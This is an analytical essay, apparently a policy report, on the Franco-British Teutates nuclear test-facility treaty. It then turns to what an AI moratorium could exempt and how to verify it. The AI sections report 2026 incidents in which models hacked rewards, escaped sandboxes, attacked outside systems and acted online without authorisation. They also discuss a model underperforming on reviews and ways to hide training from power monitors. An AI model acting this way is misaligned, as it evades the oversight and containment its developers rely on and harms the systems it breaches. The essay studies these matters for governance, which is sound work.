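The two French accelerators have worked as a pair since 2023 for both countries' programmes, according to the conference abstract *Performances of a dual-axis radiographic diagnostic for hydrotest* (2025). The date for Merlin, taken from the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise 2025 Annual Update to Parliament* (2025), is for its first pulse, not the start of regular use. Neither government appears to have announced an experiment using all three machines. The Aldermaston centre has largely fulfilled its original purpose, and Pollard told Parliament that AWE was adapting it for other programmes.

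### Small amounts of plutonium

The treaty bans fissile material from experiments at the Aldermaston centre but not from those at EPURE. CEA confirms that some experiments at EPURE may use plutonium, "but in quantities that are much too small to generate any nuclear yield". CEA presumably means that so little plutonium could not sustain a growing chain reaction, which would make these experiments subcritical.

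The brochure gives no limit in grams but describes the devices as not comparable to nuclear weapons. The American tunnels in Nevada, by contrast, can hold experiments with weapon-scale amounts of plutonium. A small sample stays well below criticality, but designers learn less from it about how a complete pit implodes. To image a full-sized implosion at EPURE, they would presumably have to replace most or all of the plutonium with another metal.

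### Two secret programmes under one roof

Each country has its own assembly hall, explosives store and offices, and only its own staff work there. Mixed teams run the rest of the building, including the control centre and the X-ray machine, and handle radiation protection.

Before an experiment, a national team checks its empty steel vessel in a shared hall, then takes the vessel into its own closed area and assembles the device inside it. Meanwhile, a mixed team spends several weeks tuning the X-ray machine. The vessel then goes to the firing point, where technicians take several more weeks to align it and connect the instruments. The mixed team operates the X-ray machine, but the national team records the data on its own equipment and sends the data home for analysis.

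The vessel therefore hides the device as well as containing the explosion. Some information probably still leaks, because operators have to match the X-ray dose and flash timing to the experiment. An experienced foreign colleague might guess from these settings roughly how dense the object is and which moment its designers care about.

The treaty settles most other questions in advance.

| Matter | Rule |
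|---|---|
| Results | Sharing the facilities does not oblige either state to share its work |
| Safety | French rules apply at EPURE, and regulators from both countries carry out joint inspections |
| Waste | It belongs to the state that produced it and normally goes back there |
| Ordinary accidents | The state running the experiment pays, with less to pay if the other's staff were negligent |
| Nuclear damage | CEA pays as the operator, and can claim against Britain if British staff were at fault |
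| Transport | Britain is liable for its components until it hands them over at a French airbase |

Safety was the hardest of these to reconcile with secrecy. CEA owns EPURE and is legally responsible for it, so it needs to know that a British explosive will not burst the vessel. But the treaty lets Britain carry out its experiments "without scrutiny" from France. As a compromise, the British nuclear safety regulator must vouch that each trial follows the approved rules and stays within the building's capacity. The French manager may inspect the British rooms only with British consent and an escort.

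Britain also has to protect American secrets. It exchanges nuclear information with the United States under a 1958 agreement, and the 2010 treaty does not change either party's obligations under other nuclear agreements. France has its own arrangement with the United States, which the two governments widened in 1996, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Par TEUTATES!* (2010). Britain and France therefore could not have pooled everything without involving the United States.

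### What the partners can see of each other's work

French staff at EPURE can see how often Britain experiments there and how large its vessels are. The mixed radiation-protection team would probably also notice the neutrons from a hydronuclear test at the old American limit of 1.8 kilograms. A barely supercritical experiment could go unnoticed, and the treaty does not require anyone to look for one.

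This puts France in an odd legal position. Under the test ban, each party must prevent nuclear explosions on territory under its control, but France has promised not to scrutinise British experiments at Valduc. It relies instead on the British regulator's assurance and on trust.

Other governments learn even less. The treaty gives them and the CTBTO no access, and it does not require either partner to announce experiments. Having foreign colleagues on site makes cheating somewhat harder, since more people would have to keep it secret. But a Russian sceptic would give that safeguard little weight, because allies who depend on the same building have a reason to stay silent.

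### Whether Teutates entrenches both arsenals

In *Teutates*, a blog for the British magazine Peace News, Bazley objected that the treaty committed both countries to 50 years of cooperation on nuclear weapons and "neatly bypassed" the test ban. The second objection is weak because EPURE studies only what happens before a nuclear explosion begins, and the negotiators of the test ban knew that laboratories would continue such work.

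The complaint about the 50-year term is stronger, because leaving is slow and expensive. Once both governments had approved the second phase of EPURE, either had to give ten years' notice to leave. If Britain left, it would still owe its share of the cost of dismantling the building. If France left within 25 years, Britain could reclaim all its invested capital. But a state whose later treaty obligations conflict with Teutates can leave after one year. Britain or France could presumably use this clause if it joined the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, so Teutates is more a financial obstacle to disarmament than a legal one.

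The governments replied that they were only maintaining their existing warheads. In their 2010 summit declaration, reprinted by the Atlantic Council, they promised "full compliance with our international obligations" and spoke of keeping warheads viable, secure and safe. A supporter quoted in Defence IQ's *UK and France agree to joint nuclear testing treaty* said that Britain needed the facilities to keep its current warheads safe and would not have to think about new ones until 2019.

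Britain committed to a new warhead, Astraea, in February 2020. The Ministry of Defence now expects EPURE to "play an important role" in developing it, and calls Astraea the first British warhead developed since underground testing ended. As in the United States, work that officials had defended as maintenance now supports a replacement. This supports Bazley's view better than the treaty's length does. The government can still answer that it would have replaced the warhead anyway, and that EPURE gives it less reason to want a nuclear test.

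### Changes since the Northwood Declaration

In the UK government's *Northwood Declaration* (2025), issued on 10 July 2025, Britain and France said that their nuclear forces were independent "but can be coordinated". The two governments also set up a Nuclear Steering Group to direct cooperation on policy, capabilities and operations. IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025) called this the most far-reaching step yet in their nuclear cooperation. A companion statement, the UK government's *Lancaster House 2.0*, promised more joint nuclear research and greater use of "the facilities in each other's countries".

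British officials watched a French nuclear exercise in December 2025, and British Typhoon fighters escorted French Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike in autumn 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK-France deepen nuclear defence ties in first joint exercise*.

The research side followed in November 2026, when the steering group agreed "to commence reciprocal use of sovereign trials facilities", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under North* (2026). This could go well beyond Teutates, because the two states designed EPURE for joint use, whereas each sovereign facility belongs to only one of them. It might also make the exchange less one-sided. In December 2025, France had no staff based under the programme at Aldermaston or at Burghfield, AWE's other main site, according to Pollard's *France* (2025).

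The announcement does not name the facilities or explain how the two states will keep their data separate. They may never publish those rules, since the commitments behind Northwood include a confidential letter of intent. The UK government's *Statement by the United Kingdom on UK-France nuclear policy and cooperation* (2026) mentions the letter but does not give its contents.

CSIS's *Northwood Declaration* credits the 2010 agreements, including Teutates, with building the trust for this closer coordination. That is plausible, but some of the trust was older. Both governments had said since 1995 that they could not imagine a threat to one country's vital interests that did not also threaten the other's.

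### What rivals could copy

Rival states could use EPURE's closed preparation rooms, sealed vessels, separate recording equipment and written rules on waste, because these protect each state without requiring it to trust the other. They could also copy the Aldermaston centre, where engineers developed an X-ray machine and cameras without using fissile material. In a similar workshop, American and Russian engineers could build and test the sealed gamma-ray instrument that inspectors would need, without either side having to bring in a warhead part.

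Other arrangements depend on Britain and France being allies. Britain relies on a building that France owns, and flies its components to a French military airbase. A rival in France's position could cut off access during a crisis or seize the components. France also accepts a British regulator's assurance that a device is safe, but the United States would be unlikely to accept one from a Russian regulator about explosives in Nevada.

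A version of this arrangement for rivals would also have to replace the promise not to scrutinise experiments with a right to measure something specific. At EPURE, the device is already inside its vessel when it reaches the shared firing point, so foreign detectors could be placed there without the host having to open its assembly rooms. Inspectors could take a gamma-ray measurement later, while the vessel was in storage.

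Britain and France could be the first to invite the CTBTO to measure a vessel that had held plutonium. EPURE's crews move the vessels into storage after an experiment, so access should be easier than in Nevada. A legal experiment might leave too little signal to test the detector, but the visit would show whether inspectors could work beside a secret device without learning its design.

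## Which AI work a frontier moratorium would permit

The nuclear powers could settle on zero yield because the chain reaction in compressed plutonium either grows or dies away, which gave them a distinct event to forbid. AI development has no such event, since models become more capable by degrees and the same operation, training on a set of examples, can teach a model chemistry or teach it to refuse a dangerous request. Governments that wanted to halt work on the most capable models but keep existing ones running and safe would have to decide which operations to allow.

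### What the proposals would stop

A frontier AI moratorium is a proposed agreement to stop or limit development of the most capable AI models. Its supporters mainly fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, many of them researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

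The most detailed text comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles, to be led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short version for general readers, argues that the treaty is needed because catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

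An earlier proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would allow more than MIRI's draft. Developers could train models above a set size under rigorous oversight, and a network of government safety institutes could pause the work if the risks became unacceptable. Maintenance would need no exemption until an institute ordered a pause, whereas under MIRI's draft any training has to fit below a limit or obtain an exemption.

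The draft sets its limits in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or modify a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. It starts with pre-training, a long run on general data. Post-training is all later training, including fine-tuning on narrower examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

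| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training run over 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but the 10²³ limit would prevent large changes to them. The team describes the numbers in its draft as best guesses. It would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

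Enforcement depends on the hardware. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster could not easily break the ban. This works only if dangerous models need a lot of computing. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds thought that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. Inspectors could not police a training run that small, which would take a single H100 about 27 hours.

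Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has recently fallen about threefold each year. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. It also restricts methods for spreading a training run over many unmonitored sites. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

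The agreement's strictness could depend on one clause, which allows the treaty's technical body to exempt "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and anything else its director considers safe. These exemptions can include training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, although the United States and China can each veto them. The clause does not list retraining a model to make it safer, so a developer would have to persuade the director that this counts as a safe activity.

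### Five kinds of work that might be exempt

The least controversial candidate is inference, which means running an existing model, with its parameters fixed, to answer questions or carry out tasks. The draft allows inference for existing services, partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running.

That judgement quickly became outdated. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from coding agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the hours worked by staff. An agent may get much less done in a day than a researcher, but a laboratory that could not train new models could still use its existing ones to search for better training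 methods.

Inspectors could confirm that chips were running a model rather than training one. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables would largely prevent a cluster from being used for training. Power use and heat also help distinguish the two. None of these checks shows what the model is working on. Reinforcement learning is also harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model spends much of the training run attempting tasks.

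Fault repair means returning a model or its software to the behaviour its developer intended. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes two cases in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model, which had started earning rewards without properly doing the tasks, and resumed from an earlier saved copy. In April it froze all changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them.

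Restoring a saved copy undoes later training, so it cannot make the model more capable than it already was. An inspector could check this by comparing the parameters with the earlier copy. But repairing the training environments will probably help a model learn more, because the tasks will work properly. That gain appears only when the developer next trains a model, so inspectors would have to detect it then.

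Security patches change the software around a model but not its parameters, for example by isolating the model from the internet or adding monitors. They are the easiest kind of work to exempt, with two complications. Monitors also use computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts this at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used for the inference being monitored, so a limit on inference would have to leave room for it. Developers also increasingly use models to find the flaws that need patching, and OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work". An inspector could verify that the parameters had not changed, but would find it harder to tell whether a model was looking for weaknesses to repair or to exploit.

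Safety retraining is further training of an existing model to remove harmful or unreliable behaviour. It uses the same chips and algorithms as training for capability. OpenAI's methods include improving the systems that score a model's attempts and discouraging the model from exploiting weak scoring. Both could make the model more capable, since a model that can no longer exploit the scoring on a programming task has to learn to write the program.

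Inspectors could measure the compute, read the training code and data, and test the model before and after training. The tests would reveal only the abilities that inspectors thought to test. Anthropic faced this problem when it had Claude devise training methods to correct alignment failures, cases in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. The company rejected a method only if it damaged one of a limited set of capabilities chosen in advance, and it acknowledges that other abilities may have suffered unnoticed. Inspectors under a moratorium would be looking for abilities that had improved, and they could miss any they had not tested.

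Evaluation measures what a model can do. One part of it, capability elicitation, looks for the model's limits using better prompts, added tools or fine-tuning. Some rules could not work without evaluation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of a rule that training must stop when a model's offensive cyber abilities reach a certain level, which would require someone to measure those abilities.

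Successful elicitation also shows how to get better performance from a model. If evaluators find a prompt that makes an old model much better at biology, anyone who learns the prompt can use it. MIRI's draft handles this inconsistently. Its definition of frontier methods excludes prompting, because prompting does not change the parameters. Under its commentary, however, restricted research includes advances in inference algorithms, and under another passage the technical body would watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. An inspector could count test runs and check whether the parameters had changed, but could not measure what the evaluators had learned.

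### When retraining makes a new model

Only safety retraining and some elicitation change the model's parameters, and existing law offers some precedents for regulating such changes. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act cover cases where one company modifies another's general-purpose model. As a rough test, the modifier takes on a model provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

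That test was written to decide who must document a model, and it would be far too loose for a moratorium. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, one third of the training compute is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 33 times the threshold at which MIRI's draft bans new training runs.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The act requires developers of models above this threshold to publish safety information, but it does not ban the models.

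The difference between the two methods becomes large when a developer retrains repeatedly. Suppose a model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and its developer then retrains it ten times for safety, using 10²³ FLOP each time, or 10 per cent of the original compute.

| Way of counting | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each post-training run separately (MIRI's draft) | 10²³ FLOP | All ten are within the limit |
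| Each modification against the original (the EU test) | One third | All ten are within the limit |
| All modifications together against the original | One third | The fourth breaks the limit, at 40 per cent |
| Original and modifications together (California's method) | Depends on the law | The total reaches 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The developer has doubled the compute used to train the model without breaking either of the first two limits. On 10,000 H100s, the ten runs would take little more than a day. If each run added 10 per cent of the running total instead of the original, the final total would be about 2.6 times the original.

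California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is too high to cover this model, but the state's method works for larger ones. A model that began at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and was retrained ten times, each time with 10 per cent of its original compute, would pass the threshold at the seventh retraining.

Doubling the compute improves a model about as much as seven or eight months of algorithmic progress at the historical rate, but does not necessarily double its ability. Ten retrainings could have a larger or smaller effect, depending on what they teach. They could add a good deal of ability if they train the model on hard programming tasks, but might add almost nothing if they only train it to decline dangerous requests.

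MIRI's draft treaty offers some protection against such a series. Runs above 10²² FLOP need the inspectors' written approval, so the inspectors would see the retrainings accumulate and could refuse the next one. They might also argue that ten closely linked runs are really one. But a developer could split the same work into a hundred runs of just under 10²² FLOP, none of which would need approval, and the pattern would then have to be detected by monitoring the chips. A simpler rule would count all of a model's training since the treaty took effect towards a single limit.

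The AI Act also broadly exempts research. It does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The exemption makes some sense in a law about products, although the Act requires developers of the largest models to notify the Commission early. In a moratorium, the same exemption would defeat the purpose, because a company could train a model far larger than any before it, never sell it, and use it internally to design the next one.

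### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work after models had broken out of their limits. Both companies wanted better containment and intended to continue development. OpenAI said, "The point is not to stop progress". Still, the pauses show which activities the developers thought they could separate from the rest of their work.

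OpenAI acted first. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that the company had suspended access to an internal model built for long tasks after limited use revealed new kinds of failure that its evaluations had missed. OpenAI then stopped some frontier models from running in its research clusters after its agents were found to have attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". The pause covered only one type of training, and only on the newest models meant for release.

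The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and any inference with tools for its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference of our frontier models" on 1 October.

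Anthropic decided what to pause based on risk. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped using "higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models" for several weeks.

| Pause | Stopped | Continued | Resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Other inference | A restricted form fairly quickly, the rest case by case |
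| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs, evaluations, service to customers | After two weeks; the largest run on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | Attempts by agents to break out of the research environments, as a security test | On 1 October, after 11 days |
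| Anthropic, summer | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments | Use of released models | Evaluations and most of the training by 31 August; some environments stayed closed |

OpenAI gave the restart date for its largest run in a September post, *Path to Astra*. The technology site tbreak reported that the August pause covered training but not inference, so OpenAI's regional computing service in the United Arab Emirates kept running.

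Both companies decided what to stop based on which models were involved, whether those models could use tools or reach the internet, and how well they were monitored, rather than on a compute threshold. MIRI's limits address a different danger, that a training run will produce a much more capable model. A moratorium that limited only training would have permitted most of the work that led to these incidents.

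OpenAI gave safety work priority but did not exempt it from the new security rules. In August it was moving safety and alignment workloads to its more secure environments first, while a significant number of other workloads waited. The repair also required running capable agents. In September OpenAI used them to look for ways out of its research environments, and they found several, including some that led to the live internet. A complete stop to inference would have prevented this test and left the flaws in place.

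Outsiders had little means of checking any of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, had called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release".

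### Incidents during evaluations

Several of the incidents behind these pauses happened during evaluations, which MIRI's draft lists first among possible exemptions. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times. An outside evaluator's test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed, and the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that the test could measure their full ability. A few days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. OpenAI's agents had also escaped from a sealed environment during an evaluation.

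Anthropic thinks cyber evaluations are unusually likely to cause such behaviour. Models do better on them by persisting and finding ways round obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. They also combine a capable model with weakened safeguards, which ordinary customers do not get. Anthropic's security work in the spring had concentrated on training and internal agents, and the company admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by others.

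The earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its records only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure.

Stopping evaluations would also be risky, because developers would know less about their models. Existing tests already miss a lot. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it has added tests aimed at the behaviour. An exemption for evaluation is therefore necessary, but it should apply only to tests in secure environments, because exempting anything called an evaluation would leave the least protected models subject to the fewest rules.

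### How broad a safety exemption should be

Developers who want wide exemptions for safety work can point to the draft's conditions for ending the moratorium. Under the draft, governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems, but it expects the hardest of these problems to appear only in very capable models. If researchers could study only old or small models, they might never encounter those problems, and the moratorium could last indefinitely.

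Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments, in which a model can earn rewards by cheating, had contributed to the summer's incidents. To test this, it deliberately trained a large model on 80 such environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while none of the company's released models behaved as badly. The experiment produced useful evidence about the cause, but a strict moratorium might well forbid it because it required training a large model to misbehave.

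The opposing argument is that developers could describe almost any training as safety work. An experiment on cheating uses the same equipment as a run to improve programming skills, and a well-chosen set of tasks can serve both purposes, much as refurbishing a warhead can also give it a new capability. A laboratory could claim that it needs a stronger model to study the risks of stronger models. If inspectors accepted that argument once, they would have trouble refusing it again.

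The dispute is sharpest over plans to have AI systems do alignment research, an approach Anthropic's alignment team is pursuing. If this worked, a short pause might be enough, and a broad exemption would shorten it further. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems could solve alignment quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build. The plan also requires researchers either to trust the systems or to get honest work out of systems they do not trust. Scher and colleagues call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". Their case is much stronger against building new models for this purpose than against letting existing models do the work.

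Critics of a broad exemption have the better argument about wording, because inspectors can measure the size of a training run but not the motive for it. A treaty could exempt work that leaves a model's parameters unchanged and give each model a fixed allowance for retraining, which developers could use for safety first. OpenAI's queue in August similarly put safety work first but held it to the same security rules as other work. Some valuable experiments would not fit within these limits. How much their loss would matter depends on whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones, which researchers cannot fully test without training the large ones.

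## How an exemption for AI capability testing could be drafted

A moratorium that gave each AI model a fixed allowance for retraining would also need rules on how to count retraining against the allowance, whom to notify and which records to keep. The test ban has no such rules for the experiments it permits, and the disputes since 1996 show where they would have helped.

In 2023 Baker made an early attempt to apply nuclear experience to AI treaties. The study found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for non-proliferation, US-Russian arms limits or test bans. Weaker predecessors had failed, and every strong system had developed from a weaker one. Baker therefore advised governments to start with a limited system for AI and give it the authority to expand. The monitoring network for test bans would miss the very small tests at the centre of today's accusations, so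 the absence of known failures there is weaker evidence of effective verification.

Baker concentrated on mechanisms built into AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six separate methods: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes could start soon, but an evasive state could probably defeat the technical methods until engineers have developed them much further.

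An exemption has to work with these incomplete tools. The table gives illustrative terms.

| Clause | Rule | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundary | Any work that changes a model's parameters counts as training, whatever its purpose; other tests are exempt in a secure facility | When a data centre trains, and roughly how much |
| 2. Common interpretation | A signed annex applies clause 1 to worked examples | What each government wants its developers to be free to do |
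| 3. Ceiling | All retraining of a model and its descendants may use 10²³ FLOP in total | Each model's ancestry and retraining compute |
| 4. Notice | Developers announce a run 72 hours ahead and report afterwards whether it took place | The timing of product and security work |
| 5. Evidence | Developers keep logs, data and saved copies of the model for two years, and lodge sealed fingerprints of them | Very little, unless an inspector challenges a record |
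| 6. Observation | Another party may send observers and install agreed instruments | Equipment, staff and possibly methods |
| 7. Review | Every six months inspectors compare each model with its abilities when the treaty began | Strengths and weaknesses, including dangerous ones |
| 8. Disputes | A commission starts work when the first states sign | Some of the evidence behind an accusation |

### A boundary that instruments can detect

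The zero-yield standard sets an exact limit that inspectors cannot measure from outside. Exempting "safety" work from an AI treaty would repeat this mistake, because no instrument can detect a developer's purpose, although some can give an indication of whether chips are training a model.

A large training run alternates about once a second between heavy computation and a quieter phase in which chips exchange results, so its power use rises and falls rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the supply to a whole data centre. With two readings a second, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Of the eight ways they tried to hide the rhythm, only extreme variation in the work done at each step succeeded. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations,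 but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale trials, this disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. Because the meter detects only the rhythm, other work with a similar cycle can set it off.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a related idea on real hardware, though only on one chip running a small model. The monitor learned from reference recordings what the operator's declared work looked like and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. But an operator could evade it by secretly training while inspectors made the recordings. Adding about 90 seconds of training to half an hour of recordings was enough to hide one disguised run completely, so inspectors would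 have to control the recording session. The experiment also used fine-tuning and did not test reinforcement learning, which looks more like ordinary use.

Clause 2 would supply the kind of joint interpretation that the five nuclear powers planned in the 1990s but never wrote. It would have a diplomatic drawback, since a government that insisted on a particular example would reveal something about its plans. The United States probably avoided defining a nuclear explosion for a similar reason.

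### A ceiling that follows every copy

Clause 3 counts all retraining toward a single limit, because the effects of retraining can add up, as small changes to a warhead can over the years. Copies of a model share that limit, because otherwise a developer could make ten copies and retrain each of them up to it.

A fixed compute allowance would become more generous over time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a cap on compute alone would not pause development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models. If algorithms improved threefold each year, then two years from now 10²³ FLOP would accomplish what takes 9 × 10²³ today. Cutting the allowance to a third of its size each year would offset this. But a moratorium that also restricted research might slow the improvement, so inspectors should base the cut on the rate they observe. The draft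 treaty by Scher and colleagues has a useful provision for surprises. The head of its technical body could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

### Notice and sealed records

Clause 4 requires a report even when a developer cancels a run, because NNSA was silent about the subcritical experiment planned for April 2025. Scher and colleagues would have developers provide much more in advance, including access to all training code and data. For a small exempt run, a sealed fingerprint of the code and data would be enough. An urgent repair could go ahead with same-day notice.

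The AI equivalent of a tagged steel vessel is a record that the developer cannot alter afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would keep the data, and the inspector would receive only the hashes. The inspector could later pick any hash and require the operator to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

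Nobody has built the device, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device would record only what enters and leaves the building, so it would miss secret training that stayed inside.

Checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, would help to fill this gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes schemes in which a developer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, so that an inspector can repeat short stretches of the run and compare the results. Fifty checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would fit on a few large hard drives, since each takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Repeating the training exactly is harder, because different chips can round numbers differently. *OVIG* (2026) proposes comparing the adjustments computed during training and accepting the small differences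 that honest runs produce. Inspectors would have to set that tolerance carefully, because a developer could try to hide cheating within it.

### Observers, reviews and a commission

A clause allowing observation exposes more about the work than any other clause. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the American and Chinese inspectors who approve larger runs would be present at the training site, though they could not remove data or storage devices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a stricter version, in which chips would not start a run until every party had signed it cryptographically. For exempt work, a right to watch is better than a right to approve, because a rival with a veto could delay an urgent safety repair.

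Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. That would let a treaty start sooner, but it would also bring rivals closer to commercial secrets. Baker notes that governments accepted similar risks when they let inspectors into nuclear plants, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Closed preparation rooms, like those at the Franco-British EPURE site, could limit what observers see.

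Clause 7 responds to the case of the W76-1, a warhead that gained a major capability through maintenance with no treaty body to assess the change. Each review has to compare the model with its performance at the start of the treaty. Suppose inspectors give a model 500 new programming tasks at each review, and it solves about 60 per cent of them. The difference between two such scores would typically vary by about 3 percentage points by chance. A retraining that adds 2 points would therefore be hard to detect, but five of them would add 10 points, which would be clear in a comparison with the original score. Inspectors would need to choose the tasks and prompts themselves, because a developer whose gains are limited would have a reason to let its model do badly.

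Clause 8 would give a commission limited powers from the start, avoiding the test ban's long wait for an Executive Council. The commission could demand preserved records, hear both sides within two weeks and publish findings of fact. Scher and colleagues also include a dispute process, but a council of the United States and China would approve challenge inspections, and its decisions to act would require consensus. On a plain reading, either country could block an inspection of itself. The commission under Clause 8 should be able to demand records by majority vote, with members from states that have no leading developer.

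### Three invented cases

To find the upper limit of a model's ability in cyber offence, a developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on hacking exercises, using 2 × 10²² FLOP. This would take about six hours on 1,000 H100 chips. The developer gives notice, seals the logs and lets observers see only whether the result exceeds an agreed danger level.

The run is legal but uses a fifth of the model's allowance. Clause 3 therefore gives the developer a reason to test gently, which may understate the danger. A better rule would give test copies a separate allowance, provided that the tuned copy stays in the secure facility and the records of any released model start from the untuned version. Inspectors could check the records by repeating parts of the training. They could not be certain that the tuned copy had stayed in the facility, and even if it had, the staff would remember which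 methods had worked.

**A safety retraining that also improves coding.** Another developer uses 3 × 10²² FLOP to stop its model from cheating on programming tests. The cheating stops, and the model's score on inspectors' coding tasks rises from 60 to 68 per cent. The run comes out of the allowance whatever its purpose, and the 8-point gain counts at the next review, so nobody has to decide whether the run was safety work.

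Suppose the annex allows a total gain of 10 points and an earlier retraining had already added 4. The model is now 2 points over the limit, so its remaining allowance is frozen. The developer can keep the safer model in service, restore an older checkpoint or patch the surrounding software, but cannot retrain. If a dangerous fault then appeared that only retraining could fix, the commission would need the power to release part of the allowance so that the developer could fix it.

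**An undeclared evaluation on rented hardware.** A contractor rents 64 H100s for a weekend and fine-tunes an openly available model to attack computer networks, without telling anyone. The run uses about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. A power monitor might flag the training if the cloud company had declared only ordinary model use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends challenge inspections of suspect sites and usage logs linked to verified customer identities. The logs would lead inspectors to the contractor.

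The contractor has broken the notice rule, but the ceiling is harder to apply. If the run counted against the model's allowance, anyone could use up a competitor's allowance by retraining the competitor's public model. For openly available models, the treaty would have to count the run against the allowance of whoever carried it out.
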